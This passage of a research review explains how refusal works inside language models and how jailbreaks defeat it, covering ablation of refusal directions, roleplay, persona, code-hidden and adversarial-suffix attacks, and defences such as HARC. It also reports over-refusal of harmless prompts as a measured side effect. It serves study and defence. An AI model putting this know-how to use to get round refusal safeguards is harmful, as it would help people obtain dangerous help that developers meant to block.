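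Adding any of the eleven directions nevertheless had a similar effect on how often the model refused. At the highest strength, each made Gemma refuse roughly 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. This similarity is weak evidence, because when a model refuses nearly everything, there is no trade-off left to measure between refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. At a moderate strength, Gemma refused 91 to 99% of harmful prompts, depending on the direction, but its refusal rate on harmless prompts varied more, from 38 to 82%.

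Some of this spread arises because certain directions need a larger push to have the same effect. A fairer comparison uses settings that give equal refusal of harmful prompts:

| Direction added to Gemma 2 9B | Strength | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 30 | 98% | 65% |
| Help with crimes | 30 | 98% | 66% |
| Questions with no determinate answer | 60 | 98% | 71% |
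| Unqualified professional advice | 30 | 98% | 82% |

The trade-offs are similar but not identical. With only 100 prompts in each column, small differences mean little.

The directions differed more in the kind of refusal they produced. Adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human made Gemma explain every refusal by its lack of abilities, while the crime direction led to safety or ethical reasons 88% of the time. Asked about procedures for human taxidermy, the model cited the law without steering, but said that as an AI it couldn't perform actions in the real world when steered with a direction built for capability refusals. The effect was weaker in the other two models. In Qwen 7B, the direction for requests that treat the model as human mostly produced refusals on safety grounds.

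To explain why such different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features, out of 16,384, most specific to refused prompts. Between 878 and 893 features appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. The eleven directions therefore seem to be different mixtures of largely the same features. However, they compared most categories against the same harmless prompts, which may have increased the overlap.

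Results varied much more for ablation than for addition. In Gemma, ablating a direction from any single category turned at most 14% of refusals into answers. Ablating a direction estimated from short questions across all the categories turned an average of 79% into answers over five samples. This might mean each category has its own mechanism, but the estimates were also unreliable. Two directions computed from the same collection of prompts, but with different filtering, turned 2% and 76% of refusals into answers.

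Ablating one effective safety direction and seeing which refusals remain gives better evidence for separate components. After this ablation, Gemma still refused 34 to 45% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities, compared with at most 15% in the safety-related categories. However, some of the remaining refusals may be correct, since a model can't, for example, translate a missing recording.

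### Removing several directions together

Two other methods look for groups of directions to ablate at once. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) used a self-organizing map. This is a grid of points that training spreads across the data so that neighbours on the grid end up in neighbouring regions. They fitted a four-by-four grid to the activations of 4,000 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation for harmless prompts from each point, which gave 16 candidate directions. An automated search then selected two to seven of these to ablate together, using scores from a judge model.

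Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, developed a faster method. It fits a classifier with a curved boundary, *f*, to distinguish harmful from harmless activations, and then computes

*M* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*xᵢ*) ∇*f*(*xᵢ*)ᵀ

where ∇*f*(*xᵢ*) is the direction in which the classifier's output rises fastest at activation *xᵢ*. The leading eigenvectors of *M* are the directions that affect the output most on average. This takes seconds on a laptop on which training a cone takes hours.

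The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that models answered harmfully after one, three or five directions were ablated. The studies used different judges, so figures are comparable only within a row. For the models Piras and colleagues tested, the single direction is the difference in means.

| Study | Model | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piras and colleagues | Llama-2 7B | 0 | 26 | 55 |
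| Piras and colleagues | Llama-3 8B | 15 | 86 | 86 |
| Piras and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 94 | 96 |
| Piras and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 3B | 88 | 91 | 94 |
| Winninger | Qwen3 1.7B | 73 | 72 | 94 |
| Winninger | Qwen3 4B | 52 | 83 | 92 |
| Winninger | Qwen3 8B | 20 | 62 | 73 |
| Winninger | Qwen3 14B | 6 | 17 | 19 |

Some of these gains depend on a weak baseline. Ablating one difference-in-means direction in Llama-3 8B produced harmful answers 80% of the time for Wollschläger and colleagues, but only 15% of the time for Piras and colleagues. The prompts and judges differed, but a gap this large suggests that the single direction in the second study was a poor one. The groups of directions also benefited from up to 512 rounds of trial and error with a judge, while the single direction did not.

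The directions that Piras and colleagues found are moderately or strongly aligned with one another, so they argue that requiring directions to be orthogonal, as Wollschläger and colleagues did, may discard useful ones. The two findings are compatible because two vectors 30 degrees apart still span a plane, and ablating both also reduces the part of the activation orthogonal to the first. Ablating a group of similar vectors can therefore remove much of a wide subspace.

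The Qwen3 results are harder to attribute to a bad estimate. No single direction Winninger tried worked well on the 8-billion-parameter model. The difference in means scored 7%, a direction trained by Wollschläger and colleagues' method scored 23%, and the new method scored 20%. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect. In the 14-billion-parameter model, ablating even five chosen directions produced few harmful answers, and the model's score on exam questions fell. Winninger suggests that larger models might spread refusal over more dimensions, but the method might also have missed the right directions.

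Although several of these directions helped to remove refusal from Qwen3 8B, only the first reliably induced it when added. The second induced refusal on some prompts but soon turned the output into nonsense, and the other three had little or no effect.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as *t*-dimensional if control over it improves as the number of directions rises to *t* and then levels off, both when the directions are added and when they are ablated. By this measure, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, though more than one direction worked about equally well on its own.

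The researchers then instructed the same models to refuse everything, including a request to compare nuclear fission with fusion. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals, and groups of five directions estimated from instructed refusals did not control them reliably either. The researchers estimated the safety directions from prompts alone but the instructed ones from prompts with finished responses, so the failure could partly reflect where they measured. Still, the result is further evidence that a safety direction does not control every kind of refusal.

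### When part of the refusal is in the text

Qwen3 models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and this text can also lead to refusal. Once a model has written that a request is dangerous, those words stay in its context while it generates the answer, and an edit to its activations has to overcome their influence.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open-weight reasoning model. They took 100 harmful requests, all of which the model refused, and subtracted a refusal direction under different conditions:

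| Refusal direction | Chain of thought | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted | Original, kept fixed | 39% |
| Subtracted | Removed | 70% |
| Subtracted | Written afresh during steering | 94% |
| Left alone | Copied from the steered run | 48% |

The original reasoning helped the model keep refusing, since deleting it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. Reasoning written under steering had the opposite effect and accounted for about half of the change even when the activations were not steered. Yang and colleagues did not test which sentences were responsible, and they studied only one model.

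One direction was still enough to overturn nearly all the refusals here, as long as it could influence the reasoning as well as the answer. In Winninger's experiment on Qwen3 8B, by contrast, ablating a single direction rarely worked, even though the edit was active while the model wrote its reasoning. Reasoning models evidently vary, and we can't infer from either result how many directions it would take to overturn refusals in the strongest current systems.

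### Several contributors to one decision

Whether refusal has one direction or many depends partly on what is being counted. Many vectors can each switch refusal off, since a cone contains infinitely many, and Wollschläger and colleagues cannot rule out others outside the cones they found. The number of directions that must be removed together ranges from one in many chat models to perhaps more than five in Qwen3 14B. But the decision to refuse or comply seems to have close to one independent control, because pushing the model along quite different directions produces much the same trade-off. The choice of direction mainly affects the reason the model gives.

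A simple rule can produce all of these results. Suppose four internal signals each contribute to a total, and the model refuses when

*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄ > 2.5

A plainly harmful prompt sets each of the four signals to 1, for a total of 4, and a milder one sets each to 0.75, for a total of 3. Ablating one signal lowers the milder prompt's total to 2.25, so the model answers it, but the plainly harmful prompt's total is still 3, so the model refuses it. Ablating two signals makes the model answer both, much as combined ablation worked better in Gemma 2 2B. Adding 3 to any one signal makes the model refuse a harmless prompt whose total starts at 0.

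The refusal boundary under this rule is flat, so finding several refusal directions is not evidence that the boundary is curved or ragged. The disagreement is over whether refusal passes through a single internal signal. The independent directions in Gemma 2 2B and the refusals that remain after a safety direction is ablated are both evidence against a single signal, at least in models of up to 9 billion parameters. A curved boundary would require the effect of one signal to depend on the level of another, which these experiments did not test.

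When several signals contribute to refusal, repairing one may not protect the others. Suppose an attack works by suppressing *a*₁ on the milder prompt. Retraining might make *a*₁ harder to suppress, which would stop that attack but leave attacks on the other three signals as effective as before.

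## What changes inside a model when a jailbreak succeeds

Researchers can stop a model from refusing by editing its activations, but someone using a jailbreak can change only the words of the prompt. Those words might disguise the request so well that the network no longer represents it as harmful, in which case a developer has to teach the model to detect harm behind the disguise. Or the network might still represent the harm, while the disguise weakens whatever normally turns that representation into a refusal. The developer then only has to restore the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

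### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at two tokens in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The first is the last token of the user's instruction, and the second is the last token of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, after the chat format has closed the user's turn. The models have already read the full request by the first token, but when the researchers deleted the tokens that follow the instruction, the models refused far fewer harmful requests. This suggests that refusal often forms at those later tokens.

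They began with plain requests, without jailbreaks. Harmful requests that a model refused formed one reference cluster, and harmless requests that it answered formed another. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to:

| Position | Harmful request, answered | Harmless request, refused |
|---|---|---|
| End of instruction | Near the harmful cluster | Near the harmless cluster |
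| End of prompt | Near the harmless cluster | Near the harmful cluster |

Activations group by the content of the request at the end of the instruction, and by what the model is about to do at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues note that the bottom row could also mean the model misjudged how harmful these requests were, in which case the later position would also represent harm, but incorrectly. Because clusters alone can't rule this out, the researchers turned to interventions.

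### The reply-inversion test

The difference in means at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it to a harmless request makes the model refuse, just as adding the refusal direction does. In Llama 2, the two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that perpendicular directions can still be successive steps of one process.

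The reply-inversion test separates the two by reversing the usual link between harm and refusal words. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks the model to answer "Certainly" if it could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't.

When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally leaves it at "No". When asked the same about a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and Zhao and colleagues could change this to "No" by either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction therefore favours "No" whether or not it is correct, whereas the harmfulness direction changes the answer to fit the question. Because answering "No" to a question about harm is not the same as declining to answer, the test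 shows only that the refusal direction promotes negative words, not that it makes the model decide not to help.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, repeated the test on Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used directions for particular categories of harm, after removing the part that each shares with harm in general. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the direction for hate and harassment raised the share of harmless requests that the model labelled harmful by 60.6 percentage points but made it refuse only 1.0% of them. The direction for illegal activity raised the share labelled harmful by 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. The two signals are therefore distinct, although across all the categories, directions that had more of one effect tended to have more of the other.

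### Which signal a jailbreak lowers

Zhao and colleagues then examined three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasive arguments and prompt templates. The refusal signal was low overall on these prompts, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some kinds.

Their detector, Latent Guard, labels a prompt by whether its activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. On persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to screen content. So the model still represented most of these prompts as harmful, even though it answered them. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so it was not just flagging everything. On the other jailbreaks, it performed roughly as well as Llama Guard. Retraining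 a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal.

Other attacks do lower it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three types of successful jailbreak. The table shows the averages in a late layer, where the two directions are most distinct.

| Disguise | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low |
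| Rewriting by another model | Low | High |
| Request hidden in computer code | Low | Low |

The prompts in the middle row succeeded even though the refusal signal was high, which is evidence against any account in which that signal alone decides the outcome. *JailbreakLens* (2024) also found that jailbreaks can succeed in more than one way. In Llama-2 7B, some attacks, including suffixes found by automated search, left the refusal component as strong as before but raised a component that favours helpful openings from −0.02 to 0.98.

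Harm can also become detectable after the model starts answering. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the response. For persona and rewritten prompts, these averages looked much like those for other harmful answers, even where the prompt's activations had not looked harmful. The signal was weaker for requests hidden in code. The model evidently doesn't use this late signal to stop, although a repair could use it.

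One kind of attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer, as in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026). It can't change the harmfulness signal in the prompt's activations, because the network computes those activations before it reaches the added words.

### The signal fades before the answer begins

Roleplay jailbreaks show how a harm signal can survive without producing refusal. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) pairs each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then puts both into the same fictional setting. It tests four settings on four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the settings, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and the collection of requests.

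At each position, they computed the difference in means between the harmful and harmless requests. If *r* is this contrast without roleplay and *δ* the contrast with it, the share that survives along the original direction is

*ρ* = (*δ* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*)

For example, *r* = (4, 0) and *δ* = (0.4, 1) give *ρ* = 1.6/16 = 0.1. The two kinds of request still differ, but the difference along *r* is only a tenth of its original size.

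In later layers of the three models that allowed a comparison, successful roleplay left 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast in place across the tokens of the request. At the tokens that open the answer, only 0.09 to 0.14 remained, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 when the model refused despite the roleplay. The Llama and Qwen roleplay prompts also lacked a short system message that the original prompts had, which may have contributed to the drop. However, Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

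Restoring the lost contrast at the opening tokens brought back refusal in up to 100% of cases with the best settings. Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested that edit on the same requests, so the figure is probably optimistic. On new requests, they tried a related edit that shifts activations to undo the average effect of the fictional scenario. It lowered harmful compliance by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. But it also raised refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, where it mostly made the model refuse whether or not a request was harmful.

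The format of a question can have a similar effect without any fiction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. The models received each question both with the answer options and as an open question. They refused many of the open questions but almost never refused when they had to pick a letter. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they refused in open form as on those they answered.

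In Llama, questions that the model usually refused in open form had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. When the same questions came with answer options, the similarity fell to about 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. The instruction to answer with a letter caused most of this drop. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled ten attention heads that promote the answer letters, the probability of a typical refusal token rose from under 1% to about 5%. This is evidence that choosing a letter competes with refusing, but most of the suppression of refusal remained. The results for Qwen were weaker and noisier.

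### Refusal-escape directions

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, offer a mathematical account of why such openings exist. They treat the vectors that represent the prompt as continuous, so that small changes in any direction are possible. Let *g* be the change in input that alters the refusal signal fastest, and let *U* be the set of changes that affect how the model represents the harm. The refusal-escape direction is the part of *g* that remains after removing its component in *U*:

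*R* = *g* − *P*ᵤ(*g*)

If *R* is zero, no small change can weaken refusal without also changing the represented harm. If a model's refusal signal is 2*h* + 0.5*w*, where *h* is the represented harm and *w* is an irrelevant feature such as format, then *g* = (2, 0.5) and *R* = (0, 0.5). With a threshold of 1.5, the model refuses a prompt at *h* = 1 and *w* = 0, where the signal is 2. Moving *w* to −2 lowers the signal to 1, and the model complies although *h* has not changed.

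Chen and colleagues prove that *R* is an exact sum of contributions from the parts of the network. One contribution, the terminal source, is the mismatch between the refusal direction and the harm representation near the output. The near-perpendicular directions in Llama 2 suggest such a mismatch. The terminal source and the contributions from normalization and the residual connections are nonzero at nearly all inputs in the region considered, unless special conditions hold exactly. For *R* to be zero, the attention and MLP layers would have to cancel these contributions without making answers to harmless requests worse, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

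The theorem assumes that changes that affect represented harm can be separated from those that don't. It also gives little information about size. A tiny *R* would satisfy it, but an attacker might need an enormous change in *w* to exploit it, and no actual text might produce that change. The experiments are more informative about size. Extra tokens exposed escape directions, and in successful jailbreaks the shift towards answering lay largely along the terminal contribution.

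### A closed region or a plane

The refusal boundary might be a closed surface rather than a plane. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2024) argues that harmful prompts occupy a closed region of activation space and that jailbreaks push them out of it, often into areas where harmless prompts aren't found either. The study used 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts in Vicuna-7B. Its seven attack methods included automated suffix searches, rewriting by another model and words drawn as ASCII art.

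They attribute earlier disagreements to small samples. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, a straight line seemed to separate the two groups' activations, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 of each, the groups overlapped and half of the jailbreaks fell among the harmful prompts. But these pictures compress thousands of dimensions into very few, so groups that overlap in them could still lie on opposite sides of a plane in the full space. At every layer, less than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell within the region occupied by harmful prompts.

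To test for a closed edge, Gao and colleagues moved the activations of harmful prompts by a distance *r* in a random direction *û*:

*a* ← *a* + *r* · *û*

With no shift, the model resisted more than 99% of the harmful prompts. As the shift distance *r* grew, resistance declined, most sharply over a narrow range (10 to 20 at the first layer, for example). In deeper layers, the sharpest decline came at larger distances.

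A drop in refusals after random shifts in every direction may not distinguish a closed refusing region from a flat boundary. Without rescaling, about half of all random shifts should move a prompt further into the refusing side of a flat boundary. But Vicuna rescales each activation before every attention and MLP step, so the refusal component's share of the total length matters. For example, an activation might have length 5 and a refusal component of 3, or 60% of its length. A random shift in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to both the activation and the refusal direction, so a shift of length 12 increases the total length to about 13 and reduces the refusal component to about 23% of it. A flat threshold applied after rescaling could therefore also make the model stop refusing in nearly every direction.

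Gao and colleagues' defence is more practical evidence that jailbreaks produce unusual activations. It leaves ordinary coordinates almost unchanged but compresses extreme ones towards their average. It stopped over 98% of the attacks on average and reduced performance on tests of general ability by less than 2%. The defence works without information about which attack the prompt contains, but it doesn't require the region to be closed.

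### One vector against dissimilar jailbreaks

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how jailbreaks shift a model's activations, using 352 harmful requests, 26 types of jailbreak and seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector by averaging the difference between a request's activation with and without the jailbreak. In the four more vulnerable models, these vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66 with one another. Vectors for an unsuccessful jailbreak and for an unrelated concept, happiness, were much less similar to them.

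They then subtracted one type's vector while the model processed successful jailbreaks of its own and other types. Since every test prompt had worked before the edit, the starting success rate was 100%. Ball and colleagues gave these results in their 2024 version:

| Source of the subtracted vector | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B | MPT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless suffixes | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
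| A persona | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0% | 4.3% |
| A request for an encyclopedia article | 13.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 5.7% |
| Random vector of equal length | 66.2% | 56.5% | 61.3% | 71.4% |

Editing the model with a vector estimated from one attack family stopped most attacks from other families. This is the strongest evidence here that attacks that look very different can have a common effect. However, the test used only harmful prompts, so a vector that made the model refuse everything would do equally well.

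The results also depend on where the researchers read the activations. Ball and colleagues read them at the marker that ends the instruction, after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this marker represent refusal rather than harm. Every successful jailbreak presumably lowers the refusal signal there, and subtracting the jailbreak's vector would raise it again. This could explain much of the transfer between jailbreaks. Reading at this marker could also explain why Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks usually lower perceived harm, while Zhao and colleagues found that some leave it high.

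Loss of the harmfulness signal can't fully explain what jailbreaks have in common. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors, the vectors remained almost as similar to one another as before. Jailbreaks that lowered the signal more also did not reliably succeed more often.

### Are the readouts tracking harm or wording?

All these studies summarize thousands of numbers with a few directions, and a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts may reflect only their wording. In the exploratory forum report *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace tested this with 39 snapshots of OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. For seven categories of harm, they computed a direction from harmful and harmless prompts and scored it by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above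 a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The scores were about 0.9 or higher near the start of training, when the network had learned almost nothing. Certain words are common in one set of prompts and rare in the other, and even a random network represents different words differently. When the researchers had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning, the early scores fell to between about 0.6 and 0.8.

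They also tried prompts from other collections. In the most careful comparison, they replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something benign but kept its sentence structure. An untrained network then scored about 0.5 to 0.7, and the score rose fairly steadily with training. When they also rephrased the harmless versions, scores were again high early in training, because sentence structure now distinguished the harmless prompts from the harmful ones.

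The finished OLMo models still scored well on the reworded prompts, so their harmfulness directions do not depend only on vocabulary. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) also reports that a detector built from internal activations generalizes to unseen benchmarks better than open guard models do. The objection that high accuracy on familiar prompts proves little applies to some of the studies above more than others. Gao and colleagues took harmless and harmful prompts from different collections, as did Chua and colleagues when estimating their directions. Chowdhury and colleagues compared prompts that share a topic and form, which removes many clues other than harmfulness. The reply-inversion test is also less exposed to the objection, because the harmfulness direction had to change the model's answer, not just sort prompts.

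### Reconnecting refusal to harm

If the harmfulness signal survives a disguise, a developer could try to tie refusal to that signal instead of training on examples of every disguise. Chua and colleagues tested this with HARC, a method that trains a small add-on to the model so that harmful prompts activate both the harmfulness and refusal directions and harmless prompts activate neither. HARC applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the response. The training also teaches explicit refusals and penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless prompts.

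For comparison, they trained the same model on the same data using only refusal examples. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, and its last row shows over-refusal on XSTest.

| Test | Original model | Refusal examples alone | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Rewriting by another model | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Fictional scenario | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
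| Request hidden in code | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% |

Refusal examples alone stopped most attacks of the first three types, so reconnection did not greatly extend the range of attacks covered. Its main advantage was that the model refused fewer harmless prompts than before, while training on refusal examples alone more than doubled such refusals. Some of that advantage may come from the penalty on changed answers, which was not used to train the comparison model. In Qwen 2.5 7B, HARC was also more clearly better at stopping attacks. It cut the success rate of persuasion attacks from 72.8% to 4.0%, while training on refusal examples cut it to 27.5%.

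Requests hidden in code remained the exception in both models. They produce little harmfulness signal in the prompt, so HARC has little to connect refusal to. In Llama-3.1-70B, HARC reduced this attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2%, but kept the other three attacks below 1%. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when estimating the directions, which would amount to teaching the model to recognize harmful requests hidden in code.

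Reconnecting refusal to a model's intact judgment of harm may therefore be easier than teaching that judgment again, and it seems to cause less over-refusal. Developers can also predict whether the repair will work against a new family of attacks by checking whether an attack from that family leaves the harmfulness signal high. The prediction might fail against attackers who know about the repair, since Chua and colleagues tested only attacks designed without knowledge of it. Anyone who can retrain the model can also break the new link easily, as about 160 harmful examples were enough to do so.

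## Ten thousand adversarial suffixes per model

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an automated search finds and an attacker appends to a harmful request. The same suffix can follow any request, so researchers can separate its effect from that of the request. A suffix transfers if it also works on a request or a model that the search did not use.

A suffix optimized for one request on one model could exploit a quirk of that combination, and it would then fail on other requests and models. If it works on many other requests, the refusal boundary must be weak in a similar place for all of them.

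Arditi and colleagues picked the single suffix they analysed from a set of 100 because it worked on a wide range of requests, so it reveals little about suffixes in general. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, studied 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. (Ball also led the study of jailbreak vectors described earlier.)

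### The design

The four chat models were Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 13B. For each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the researchers ran an automated search with 100 random seeds, which gave 100 suffixes per request. They then tried every suffix on the 99 other requests, making 990,000 request-suffix pairs per model. Llama 3 70B judged the answers, and a research assistant who checked 2,000 of its judgments agreed with 98.65% of them.

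Suffixes often transferred between requests in Qwen but rarely did in Llama 3.2. Within each model, some requests were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were found for but worked on others.

### Four measurements

To explain this pattern, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues measured three quantities in activation space, using the model's refusal direction *r*. Let *x*ᵢ be the activation for request *i* alone, and *x*ᵢⱼ the activation for the same request followed by suffix *j*. Refusal connectivity is how far the request extends along the refusal direction before anyone adds a suffix:

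*s*ᵢ = *r*ᵀ*x*ᵢ

The suffix push is how much the suffix reduces this:

*Δ*ᵢⱼ = *r*ᵀ*x*ᵢ − *r*ᵀ*x*ᵢⱼ

The orthogonal shift is how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions combined. If *P*(*x*) is the part of *x* that lies along *r*, then

*δ*ᵢⱼ = ‖(*x*ᵢⱼ − *P*(*x*ᵢⱼ)) − (*x*ᵢ − *P*(*x*ᵢ))‖

Suppose activations have two dimensions, *r* is (1, 0), and a suffix moves a request's activation from (3, 4) to (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 3, the push is 2, and the orthogonal shift is 1.

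The fourth quantity, semantic similarity, compares the request *p* for which the search made the suffix with the request *p*′ on which the researchers tried it. It is the cosine similarity of two vectors *E* that represent the requests' meanings:

sim(*p*, *p*′) = *E*(*p*)ᵀ*E*(*p*′) / (‖*E*(*p*)‖ ‖*E*(*p*′)‖)

The researchers took these vectors once from the model under attack and once from a separate model that specializes in comparing sentences.

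### What predicted transfer

Logistic regression estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each measured quantity. An ordinary version would treat all 990,000 pairs as independent evidence, although each request appears in 9,900 of them and may simply be an easy target. A mixed-effects version gives every request and every suffix its own adjustment, for being generally weak or generally strong:

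log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁*s* + *β*₂*Δ* + *β*₃*δ* + (adjustment for request) + (adjustment for suffix)

Here *p* is the chance that the suffix works. The full model also includes products of the three quantities and an adjustment shared by suffixes made for the same request. Each quantity is measured in standard deviations, so raising one by a standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e*^*β* when the others are at their averages. For Qwen, the coefficient of the push is 3.05, so raising it by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by *e*^3.05, or about 21.

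The table gives the results for the push. The middle column gives the chance of success for a typical request and suffix, calculated from the published coefficients, first with an average push and then with a push one standard deviation larger.

| Model | Coefficient of push | Odds multiplied by | Chance of success | Marginal R² | Conditional R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.05 | 21 | 2.9% → 39% | 0.69 | 0.84 |
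| Vicuna 13B | 3.45 | 32 | 0.7% → 19% | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.61 | 37 | 0.06% → 2.1% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.06 | 3 | 0.14% → 0.41% | 0.19 | 0.66 |

Marginal R² is the share of the variation that the three measured quantities explain, and conditional R² also includes the share explained by adjustments for individual requests and suffixes. The three quantities explain about half or more of the variation in three models but only a fifth in Llama 3.2. The chance of success can also remain small despite a large multiplier, as in Llama 2.

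Unlike the push, refusal connectivity lowered the odds of a successful attack. An increase of one standard deviation divided the odds by about 4 in Qwen and Llama 2, and by about 130 in Vicuna, where connectivity had a larger effect than the push. Part of the effect in Vicuna comes from harmful requests in the 990,000 pairs that the model answers even without a suffix. In Llama 3.2, connectivity had no statistically significant effect.

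Similarity of meaning on its own explained less than 5% of the variation in every model, and less than 1% when the researchers measured it with the independent sentence model. A suffix made for a request about fraud is therefore not much more likely to work on another request about fraud than on one about weapons.

### A weak side that requests share unequally

These results fit a flat boundary fairly well. Under the flat rule, only the component remaining along *r*, *s* − *Δ*, matters. Connectivity should then hinder an attack and the push should help it, as they did. Equal amounts of each should also have equal and opposite effects, but the published coefficients are per standard deviation, so they don't show whether they do.

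A flat boundary also explains why one suffix can work on many requests. Suppose the threshold is 2 and three harmful requests start at 2.5, 3 and 4. A suffix that lowers each by 1.2 gets the first two below the threshold, whatever they are about, and one that lowers each by 2.5 gets all three below it.

The identity of the request and suffix explained variation that the push and connectivity did not, from 0.15 of the variation in Qwen to 0.47 in Llama 3.2. Requests are therefore vulnerable in a shared direction, but some are much more vulnerable there than their position along the refusal direction would suggest. Part of the difference may be unrelated to refusal, since a model with 1 billion parameters might agree to help but give an answer too poor for the judge to count as harmful.

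Under the flat rule, the orthogonal shift should not affect transfer. Considered alone, a larger shift was associated with more transfer in all four models. When the other quantities were included, the shift's effect shrank in every model except Vicuna. It was positive in Qwen and Llama 3.2 but negative in Vicuna and Llama 2. This is weak evidence about the boundary's shape in other directions, because the shift measures only how far the activation moved. If some sideways movements helped an attack and others hindered it, their effects could cancel out.

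### Why the push may not be the cause

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues read the activations at the end of the prompt, and Zhao and colleagues found that activations there reflect what the model is about to do. A large push might therefore be an early sign of compliance rather than its cause. Ablation experiments show that removing the refusal component can cause compliance, but they don't show that every successful suffix works this way. In *JailbreakLens*, some suffixes succeeded against Llama-2 7B while leaving the refusal component as strong as before.

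In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied an earlier step, how information flows from the suffix to the last few tokens of the prompt. They made 1,200 suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and tried them on 741 harmful instructions. Most worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%.

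When the researchers stopped the last tokens of the prompt from attending to the suffix, nearly every attack failed. Most suffixes usually failed under this block even when the researchers began the model's answer with an agreeable opening, so the suffix does more than make the model begin with a word like "Sure". Copying the attention outputs at those last tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

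To measure how much the suffix contributes, they split the attention output *y* at the final token into the parts that come from each stretch of the prompt:

share of suffix = (*y*(suffix) · *y*) / (*y* · *y*)

The shares of all the stretches add up to 1. In the upper half of the network, the suffixes' shares were more than 1.5 times those of other appended text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful instruction's share was much smaller. Suffixes with larger shares also tended to work on more instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at the most informative layers. The link persisted among attacks that the model refused, so it does not merely reflect whether the model complied.

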